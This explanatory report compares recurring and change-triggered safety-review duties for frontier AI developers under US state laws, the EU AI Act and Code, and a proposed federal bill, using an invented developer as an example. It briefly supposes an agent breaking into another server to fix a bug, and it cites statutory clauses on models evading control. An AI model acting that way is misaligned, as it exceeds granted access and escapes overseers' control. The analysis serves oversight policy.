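# Annual and post-change compliance reviews for frontier AI systems, and what counts as a material change in capability

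## What would be demonstrated, by whom and to whom?

In a compliance review, a company has to show that it still meets its safety obligations for a frontier AI model. Some reviews happen on a fixed schedule, usually once a year, and others follow a change to the model or to the product around it. Frontier models are highly capable, general-purpose models that take very large amounts of computing power to train, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on them, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union regulates them through its AI Act, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add federal duties. Lawmakers have not agreed on how much a model's abilities have to change before the earlier safety work is no longer enough.

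A safety test covers one version of a system, in one configuration, on one date. Suppose a team tests a system in March, with web access switched off and a filter on the outputs, and concludes that it is safe enough to sell. By June the company may have trained the model further, given it a web browser, replaced the filter and signed up a million more users. The March conclusion may still be true, but nobody has shown that it applies to the changed system.

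### What a safety conclusion rests on

Four kinds of fact usually hold up a safety conclusion, and any of them can change while the others stay put.

- Capability is what a system can do when a competent person tries hard to get it to do it.
- Propensity is what the system tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. An agent whose user wants a bug fixed might, for instance, break into another server because the answer is there.
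- Safeguards are the measures that stand between capability and damage: training that makes the model refuse, filters, identity checks on customers, monitoring.
- Deployment conditions cover who can use the system, with which tools and permissions, and at what scale.

A typical conclusion relies on several of these at once. A developer might argue that its model could give a trained chemist some dangerous help, but that a filter stops nearly all such requests and only verified customers have access. If the company then installs a cheaper filter, the argument loses a premise even though the model hasn't changed. Publishing the model for anyone to download weakens the argument further, because outsiders can then remove the safeguards. A model can also get much better at translating poetry without affecting any conclusion about weapons. A change in capability is therefore neither necessary nor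 sufficient to make a safety conclusion obsolete, though it is probably the hardest of the four changes to anticipate.

The statutes mix capability, safeguards and propensity together. California's frontier law, SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53*, 2025), the incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. The weapons clause is mostly about capability and safeguards. The other two also depend on propensity, and a developer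 could discover a bad propensity in a model whose test scores had not changed.

### Evaluation, attestation, audit and approval

People use "review" for four different acts, and a company can pass one while failing another.

Evaluating a model means testing it and interpreting the results to reach a finding about the system. The developer's staff usually do this, sometimes with outside testers, whose work is still evaluation rather than auditing.

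An attestation is a signed statement by a responsible person that the company met stated requirements over a stated period. The fullest legislative model is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Each year, a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance and sent it to the state's attorney general. The officer would have had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had read, and assess the risk that following the company's safety protocol might not be enough to prevent serious harm. That risk assessment is unusual because the signatory would have had to assess the quality of the rules as well as compliance with them.

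In an audit, an independent party tests such a statement against evidence and gives a conclusion. What that conclusion shows depends on the standard the auditor applies. The annual audit in Illinois's new law checks whether a developer followed its own frontier AI framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audit does not evaluate the model's capability or the adequacy of the safeguards. A company with a lax framework would therefore probably pass if its records showed that it had followed that framework.

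The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, separates compliance from adequacy. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they complied with their own frameworks. Very large ones would also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is far harder to assess than compliance, and there is no accepted method for assessing it.

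Neither California nor New York requires a company to get a regulator's approval before going ahead. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes close in its wording, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement must list only names, addresses, owners and contact persons, unless the supervising office asks for more. The procedure resembles company registration, and the Act does not require the office to decide whether a model is safe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar logic in California's law, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

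### A year at an invented company

Larkfield is an invented developer working under an invented scheme that requires a signed statement and an audit each year. The scheme is a simplified version of what SB 1047 would have required.

In January Larkfield finishes a model, and its safety team evaluates it. The team finds that the model helps a trained biologist only slightly more than a search engine does, and that a filter catches most dangerous questions. Larkfield releases the model as a chat product. This exact version and configuration becomes the reviewed baseline for all later comparisons.

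In April, Larkfield lets the model run code and work unattended for several hours. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change. The team repeats its hacking tests anyway, and the model now completes attacks that it failed in January. Larkfield adds monitoring, limits the feature to business customers and writes a new conclusion. This is again an evaluation that nobody signs and that involves no outsider. The January finding on cyberattacks no longer holds. The finding on biology probably still does, though someone should check.

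In September, engineers train the model a little more on customer-service conversations and install a cheaper filter in the same release. Capability scores barely change. The team logs the change as not needing a full review and does not retest the filter.

In December the chief technology officer signs the annual statement saying that Larkfield followed its framework throughout the year. The statement covers three configurations and one decision not to look further. The officer did not personally test anything and relies on reports from staff.

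In February the auditor arrives, reads the change log and asks for the September records. Larkfield's framework requires a retest whenever a safeguard changes, so the auditor reports a deviation. The auditor may well have reached that conclusion without prompting the model. The regulator receives the statement and the audit report, and can ask questions or go to court over a false claim. Larkfield released both changes on the dates it chose, without the regulator's approval. Under an approval regime, it would have had to wait for the regulator's decision before releasing the April feature.

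The weaker filter had by then been running for about five months. A yearly statement covers the past year, so if nothing else in the scheme is triggered by changes, an error can last most of a year before anyone outside the company could notice it.

### Who has to do the demonstrating

Proposals for such reviews often put the duty on "the operator", which is ambiguous. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses the term to cover providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic chatbot, uses a system professionally under its own authority.

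The US frontier laws mainly bind the developer. California defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. These laws also use the verb "deploy", but in nearly the opposite sense to European law. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, to deploy a model is to make it available to a third party. A Californian developer therefore deploys a model when it opens it to customers, whom European law would call deployers or, if they build products of their own, providers.

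A company that sells a legal-research assistant built on a model rented from Larkfield has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue, because it has not trained a frontier model. Light fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised data set) should not change this, since the definition depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. In the EU, the same company is the provider of an AI system and has whatever duties apply to that system, while Larkfield keeps the duties that apply to the model.

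This leaves a gap in the American arrangement. The assistant's maker may connect the model to document stores, email accounts and payment systems, and the combination may be able to do things that Larkfield never tested. Larkfield's annual statement would describe the model as Larkfield knows it, and no one in the chain has to report that the combination has changed. A developer still has some reason to think about what its customers build, because SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software only where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

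It is also hard to tell whether a change was made to the model or to the product. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They report that official definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly at the boundary between model and system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Courts already have to draw this line. In China's AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, the court held the developers of a chat application, rather than the maker of the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because components of the application had elicited it. Under Sun and colleagues'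 definitions, Larkfield's April change altered the system but not the model.

### Which developers are covered

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute as the entry test, often with a measure of company size on top.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. For language models, a common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. If one chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 25,000 such chips take roughly three months to perform 10^26 operations and nine days to perform 10^25.

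| Law or bill | Training compute | Company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, for the heavier duties | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | above 10^26 | same as California | takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | above 10^26 | same as California | takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
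| EU AI Act | above 10^25, for a presumption of "systemic risk" | none | duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | above 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | bill |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | above 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | bill |

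Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Before New York arrived at its present test, an earlier State Senate text used a test based on whether a developer had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training compute. A spending test covers a laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing, while a $500 million revenue test exempts it from the heavier duties. The federal bill would count such a laboratory as a large developer only if its revenue over 36 months also exceeded $50 million.

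The EU threshold works differently from the American ones. A model above 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

California and New York also count training after the original run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run becomes a frontier model once later training adds another 2 × 10^25.

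A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can at least partly check it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology has to weigh both considerations when it recommends updates to the definitions each year. A compute threshold can settle which companies owe a review, but it is a poor guide to when they owe one, because compute measures what went into a model and not what the model can do. New York's earlier bill covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, but the final law leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Larkfield's April change added a dangerous ability without any training.

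### How the audit duty came and went

California's SB 1047 introduced the yearly outside audit to American frontier AI legislation. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with costly fine-tuned versions of them. It set separate requirements for an assessment of each model before release, a signed statement every year, and, from January 2026, a yearly third-party audit. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the following year the legislature passed SB 53, which has neither the audit nor the prohibition.

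New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, would also have required large developers to retain third-party auditors and report to the attorney general every year. According to MultiState, an amendment removed that clause before the governor's final negotiations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says instead that the state passed the requirement, then dropped it after months of talks under heavy industry influence. Both accounts agree that the final law does not include it. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes also deleted a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York developers will therefore have something fairly narrow to demonstrate. A developer must have a framework, follow it and describe its risks honestly, but no provision sets a level of safety that the model has to reach.

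Illinois revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, established auditing methods or settled safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this objection weak, because the audits start only in 2028 and because auditors can check a company against its own framework without agreeing on what "safe" means. The second reason holds only where frameworks contain commitments specific enough for an auditor to tell whether the company has kept them. But the Center concedes that several existing frameworks contain lines such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

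## What must frontier developers already show on a fixed schedule?

California has the only American frontier law in force, and it requires no audit. Under that law, a developer's only recurring duties are to review its own rules once a year and send a state office short summaries in between. More recurring duties will begin in January 2027, when New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, and more will follow in 2028. The European Union already goes further in one respect by expecting regular reports about particular models.

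### California

Both of California's recurring duties fall on large frontier developers only.

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frontier AI frameworks at least once a year. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes this as an annual update, but the law requires an update only where appropriate, so a company that reviews its framework and changes nothing has complied. A company that makes a material modification has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. If it changes nothing, it doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it reviewed the framework carefully, briefly or not at all.

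The other duty concerns internal use. Companies often run new models on their own code and research before release, when no customer could notice a problem. According to the digest of SB 53 at CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks the state's bills, a large developer must by default send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, without needing its agreement.

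The word "any" may leave a gap, because a company that made no assessment in a given quarter seems to have nothing to summarise. But its framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use, so a company that skipped an assessment it had promised there would still be breaking its framework.

The state's attorney general enforces the law in court. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

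### New York

The amended RAISE Act repeats California's two duties and adds a registration that companies must renew. The New York State Senate's copy of the codified law gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the whole article and lists no later date for any recurring duty.

The quarterly summaries will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A developer can again ask for a different schedule, but here the office must agree. New York exempts reports of these assessments from its public-records law. From January 2028, the office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That report may be the only place where the contents of the summaries are disclosed, and only in general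 terms.

Developers register by filing a disclosure statement that lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the filed information changes materially. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a company that has no current statement on file or leaves false information uncorrected.

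The main penalties are larger. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment cut these figures from $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The violations that carry these penalties do not include missing the yearly framework review. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment penalizes large developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own framework. A large developer that skipped its review would therefore be liable only if its framework had promised one. It probably will have, since the framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it. Smaller frontier developers must provide a short report with each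 new model, but the main penalty clause does not apply to them.

New York's office can adopt rules to implement the Act, and in doing so it may consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could therefore add to developers' scheduled reporting without new legislation.

### Illinois

Law firms give slightly different start dates for the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine says the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from January 2027 and the framework and audit obligations from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Act takes effect in 2027 and "certain obligations", including the audit, take effect a year later. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in 2027 and only the framework and audit provisions start in 2028.

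The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, clears up most of this, because it dates some duties individually and leaves others undated:

- The disclosure statement is due from 1 January 2027, with renewal every year.
- The framework is due from 1 January 2028. The yearly review has no date of its own, but until 2028 there is no Illinois framework to review.
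- The yearly audit starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.
- The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use have no date.

The firms agree on every date in the text, and the main open question is when the quarterly summaries begin. An undated duty would normally begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027, and this reading best fits Wilson Sonsini's wording. Someone could argue for 2028 because the summaries are in the same section as the framework and the audit. But that argument is hardly worth a company's time, since New York will require much the same summary from January 2027.

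The 90-day rule gives companies that newly become large developers time to retain an auditor. For example, a company that already has a frontier model and first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. It has to retain an auditor from 1 April. The framework has no such grace period, so the company should have its framework on its website on 1 January. For developers that already qualify as large, the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028.

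On that date, however, a company only has to start retaining an auditor each year. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Once the company receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Those two bodies can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the company keep its redactions in place. The Act's public-records exemptions are written as if officials will sometimes hold an unredacted version, so the drafters may have expected more sharing than they required. The audit must cover compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty, including the quarterly summaries, so it checks slightly more than whether the company followed its own rules.

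The Illinois attorney general can seek the same $1 million and $3 million penalties as in New York, and Illinois also makes it a violation not to have an audit. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade such a company to hire an auditor, although a public lawsuit over a missing audit might. The fine for late or false disclosure statements is $1,000 a day, as in New York.

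### The European Union

In Europe, the fixed intervals come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, rather than from the AI Act itself. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the code sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

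A signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report on each such model. The report describes the model, its risks and the measures against them, and it has to justify the company's view that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market, the AI Office has to receive an updated report at least every six months. The Code makes three exceptions:

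- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. (Affordances are what the model has access to, such as tools and permissions.)
- The signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already gone through the full assessment, for every systemic risk identified.

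The exceptions narrow the rule considerably. A company doesn't have to file six-monthly reports on an unchanged model, however long it stays on sale. A company that replaces its best model every few months may seldom reach the deadline, because the older model drops out of the top group or its successor is less than a month away. The rule still applies when a company makes a series of small updates over half a year and considers none of them worth reporting by itself. Larger changes call for an updated report when they happen.

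Signatories also assess their own frameworks at least every twelve months. They send the reports to the AI Office and publish a summarised version only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In California, by contrast, the framework is public from the start, and the state office receives little beyond the summaries and incident reports.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines are for breaching the Act, and a late Model Report isn't automatically a breach, but a signatory that ignores the Code loses its simplest evidence of compliance. Providers whose models were already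 on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

### The federal bill

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as introduced on 23 July 2026, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and also referred to the science committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it.

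Most of the schedule in the U.S. House bill is similar to the one in the Illinois law. The bill would require a large developer to review its framework and renew a disclosure statement every year. The developer would also send a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at least every three months, unless the government agrees to another schedule. The bill refers to a summary of "an assessment", while the state laws refer to "any assessment", which makes it harder to argue that a quarter without an assessment needs no summary.

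The first compliance audit would be due within a year of enactment or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, and then annually. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that this auditor would not need a federal licence. The licensed verifiers of very large developers would report at least every six months, and could report more often depending on how severe the risks are and how quickly they change. Each report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable one.

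Auditors could also have more to test than in Illinois. State law prescribes the topics a framework covers but lets the company decide how strict to be on each. The Under Secretary, by contrast, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review those requirements every year.

The bill would set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and count each day a violation continues separately. A company whose audit was 100 days late could owe up to $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times the state rate. The federal attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the bill's reports.

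Companies might still prefer the federal version because one set of duties would replace three. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The summary also describes an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Here the government would have to justify its restrictions repeatedly. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding.

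### Voluntary promises

The accord that the White House announced in September 2026 is voluntary. It does not add a deadline that a regulator could enforce.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish their own frameworks, which SB 53 requires companies of their size to review at least once a year. A company can commit in its framework to a shorter interval, such as a public risk report every quarter. If it then misses a date, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty. If the promise appeared only in a blog post, breaking it would not count as failing to comply with the framework, though a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still get a company into trouble wherever it appeared.

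Because the law penalises broken commitments but doesn't require any particular ones, companies have a reason to keep theirs modest and avoid firm dates. A developer that commits to quarterly reports takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer commitments avoids. It can remove the commitment later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. How much this matters in practice is unclear, since companies also have reasons to look careful.

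### Duties about the company and duties about a model

Nearly all of the scheduled requirements in the United States concern the company's conduct. The disclosure statement identifies the company, the framework review covers its rules, and the audit covers whether it followed those rules and the law. None of these requires anyone to test a model that is already on sale.

The quarterly summaries come closer, because a developer assessing internal use has to consider what the models inside the company can do. But a summary may cover several models together, and it leaves out the risk from customers' use. The federal bill's six-monthly verification would also fall between the two kinds. The verifier would examine the developer's framework, governance and safeguards, but would find it hard to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk without looking at the models.

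Under the state laws, the transparency report is the one duty that clearly applies to a particular model. It is due when a company releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, rather than at regular intervals. Among the regimes described here, only the EU Code requires reports about a particular model on a fixed schedule.

Suppose that in 2028 Larkfield, the invented developer, is large enough for all three state laws to apply. Over the year it sends twelve quarterly summaries, four to each state, probably with nearly the same text. It reviews its framework, renews its Illinois disclosure statement and retains an auditor. It could do all of this on time without repeating the biology tests on the model it released in January, unless its own framework required it to. If Larkfield had also signed the EU Code and the model was among its best, the code-execution feature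 it added in April would count as a change in affordances. Larkfield would then have to send the AI Office an updated report no later than six months after the last one, unless one of the other two exceptions applied.

### What a compliance claim can be checked against

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released models without risk assessments it had committed to publish. The allegation shows which records outsiders have to work with, though it is not a finding, and such disputes can depend on fairly small points.

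Outsiders need no technical skill or access to the company to check whether it published on time. They have the text of the commitment, the date the model became available and whatever the company had published by then. If a framework promises an assessment with every major release, anybody can see when a major release comes without one. Outsiders can check transparency reports the same way, because the developer has to publish them before or at release.

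A company in that position may answer that no report was due because the release was neither a new model nor a substantially modified one. It may say that the promise was in a document other than the framework. Or it may point to the information elsewhere, since New York and Illinois accept it as part of a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a model. The first answer is the hardest to test from outside because it depends on how much the model changed, and most of the evidence on that is inside the company.

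If a company has not published an assessment of a model, it may have done the assessment without publishing the result, which breaches a publication duty. Or it may never have assessed the model, which breaches the framework and is far more worrying. Only someone with access to internal records can tell which happened.

The quarterly summaries offer outsiders even less, since they are confidential. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement of California's law will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter rules, and its argument leaves out the incident reports that developers have to file, but it seems right about the yearly framework review. In California, an outsider can check that a framework exists and compare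 its promises with what the company publishes, but can learn most of the rest only if an insider talks. The Illinois audit will be the first American arrangement to give someone from outside the company a legal right to see the records.

The table compares the recurring duties. The quarterly summaries allow for another reasonable schedule in every case.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code and AI Act |
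|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | first audit within a year of enactment | duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Framework review (company) | yearly | yearly | yearly | yearly | yearly |
| Disclosure statement (company) | none | every two years | yearly | yearly | none |
| Independent compliance audit (company) | none | none | yearly | yearly | none |
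| Summary of risk from internal use (mixed) | every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | every three months, to the emergency management agency | every three months, to the Under Secretary of Commerce | no separate summary |
| Outside report on adequacy (mixed) | none | none | none | at least every six months, very large developers only | none |
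| Recurring report on a particular model | none | none | none | none | at least every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions |
| What the public sees | framework | framework | framework, redacted audit report | framework, redacted audit report | summaries, where necessary |
| Enforcer | state attorney general | state attorney general; the office for disclosure statements | state attorney general; the agency for disclosure statements | federal attorney general and participating state ones | European Commission |
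| Main maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

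## Which changes do laws and company policies say require a new review?

American lawmakers attach different duties to changing a model and changing the framework that governs a developer's models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish and justify the change but doesn't have to test it. Releasing a "substantially modified" version of a model requires a new transparency report.

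Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that its biology filter will stop 99% of dangerous requests, then lowers the figure to 95%. It must publish an explanation within 30 days, even though the model hasn't changed. If Larkfield instead trains the model until it can find flaws in banking software, but doesn't change the framework, the company doesn't have to publish this kind of explanation. It must publish a transparency report only if the new version counts as substantially modified.

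The terms are easy to confuse, partly because California's law also uses "material modifications" in its rule for adding up a model's training compute. That rule determines which models the law covers, not when a covered model needs a new report.

### "Substantially modified" in the state laws

Neither California's law nor New York's defines "substantially modified", though they define twelve and sixteen other terms, respectively. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California almost word for word on this point. Illinois uses the same trigger, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and probably doesn't define the phrase either, since its definitions closely follow those of the other two states.

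California requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The company therefore writes its own test, and the state can penalise it for not following that test. Larkfield could promise a new report whenever an update raises a model's success rate on hacking tests by ten percentage points, or whenever senior staff judge that the risk has changed significantly. Both promises describe how Larkfield decides, but an outsider could catch the company breaking only the first.

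New York may be slightly stricter about vague answers. A Californian framework "describes how" the developer approaches the question, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles it. An enforcer could argue that merely citing senior judgement lacks detail. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but neither state requires them to have a framework, so they need not publish any criterion.

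An older California law, AB 2013 of 2024, defines a phrase similar to the one in SB 53. It requires developers to document their training data, and to do so again after a "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. The definition covers updates that materially change a system's functionality or performance, including those made by retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53's introductory digest mentions the older law, and a court might borrow its definition, though SB 53 does not instruct it to.

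No California agency can decide by regulation what counts as a substantial modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about key definitions, such as "frontier model". In the final version, only the legislature can change them. New York's new office can make rules, so it could perhaps decide what counts there.

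It is also unclear whether a change outside the model's weights can modify "the model". Sun and colleagues propose definitions under which a browser or an output filter is part of the surrounding system. But California and New York both define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs, which is broad enough to include a filter. Elsewhere, both laws describe a model as something a developer trains, and developers don't train browser tools in that sense. A company could therefore reasonably argue for leaving tools and filters out of its criterion.

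Wherever a company sets its threshold for a new transparency report, the duty to publish one begins only when it makes the modified version available to a third party. A company that retrains a model and uses it only for its own research owes no report, though the risk may appear in its quarterly summary. A new report also doesn't have to include new tests. A large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, so if the framework doesn't require a new assessment after a certain kind of change, the developer can truthfully report that it made none.

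A separate Illinois bill, *SB3444*, compares a model directly with one the developer has already evaluated, rather than with the company's own criterion. Some of the bill's duties would not apply if the developer reasonably foresees no "material difference" between the two models in capabilities or in risks of critical harm. This wording covers both a more capable model and one with weaker safeguards. However, the exemption depends on what the developer foresees before testing, and dangerous capabilities sometimes emerge unexpectedly.

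### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The federal bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives three examples: enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a new feature.

The definition fits Larkfield's April change, when the company let its model run code and work unattended, because that was a new feature that called for new hacking tests. Retraining is harder to fit under the definition. Suppose Larkfield trains the model further with reinforcement learning, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises from 20% to 60%. The company then puts the new weights into the same chat product, with the same customers, tools and filters. The model is now far more dangerous, but on an ordinary reading, Larkfield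 hasn't changed how it deploys the model.

There are two ways to argue that the bill covers this anyway. One relies on its definition of a frontier model, which counts compute from "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves substantial modifications. I don't think the clause is strong support for this argument, though.

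The compute clause has a different purpose, and applying the deployment definition to it gives an odd result, because adding a feature or releasing weights takes hardly any training compute. The drafters seem to have used the term loosely in that clause.

The other argument is that the retrained model is "new". The bill requires a transparency report for new models as well as for substantially modified ones, but it doesn't define "new" either. The argument looks strong if Larkfield gives the retrained version a new name and a launch date. It looks weaker if Larkfield quietly updates the weights under the old name, even though a report would be more useful for safety in that case.

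Regulators could remove much of the doubt. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for both kinds of modification. The criteria would have to fit the statutory definition, and a rule that treated every capability gain as a change in deployment would likely be challenged in court. Developers might have to apply the definition for some months before the criteria existed, because the transparency provision has no later start date of its own. Large developers would also have to describe in their frameworks how they identify substantial modifications, as in California.

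Under the bill, a "material modification" to a framework includes a significant change in the assessment, mitigation or management of catastrophic risk that a developer carries out under the framework. If Larkfield stopped using its biology filter without editing the text of its published framework, it would arguably still have made a material modification, and it would have 30 days to publish a justification. The state laws have no such definition. Under those laws, a developer that drops a safeguard promised in its framework breaches the framework, but dropping a safeguard that the framework never mentioned may be neither a breach nor a modification.

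### When European developers must update a report

The European test starts from the safety argument. Under the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the developer itself listed in the report as one that would defeat the justification has come about.
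- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training (training after the main run), additional tools or more inference compute, the computing power that the model uses while answering.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into other systems, to a material extent.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
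- New developments have made the earlier tests less informative, have materially improved testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Retraining that raises capability is on this list, whether or not the deployment changes. So is letting the model reason for longer, which a developer can do by changing a setting. The last two grounds can apply even if the developer has changed nothing. If another company's similar model helps someone attack a hospital network, Larkfield may have to reopen its own report. It may also have to do so if researchers publish a better way to draw out a model's hacking skills and Larkfield's January tests turn out to have missed half of them.

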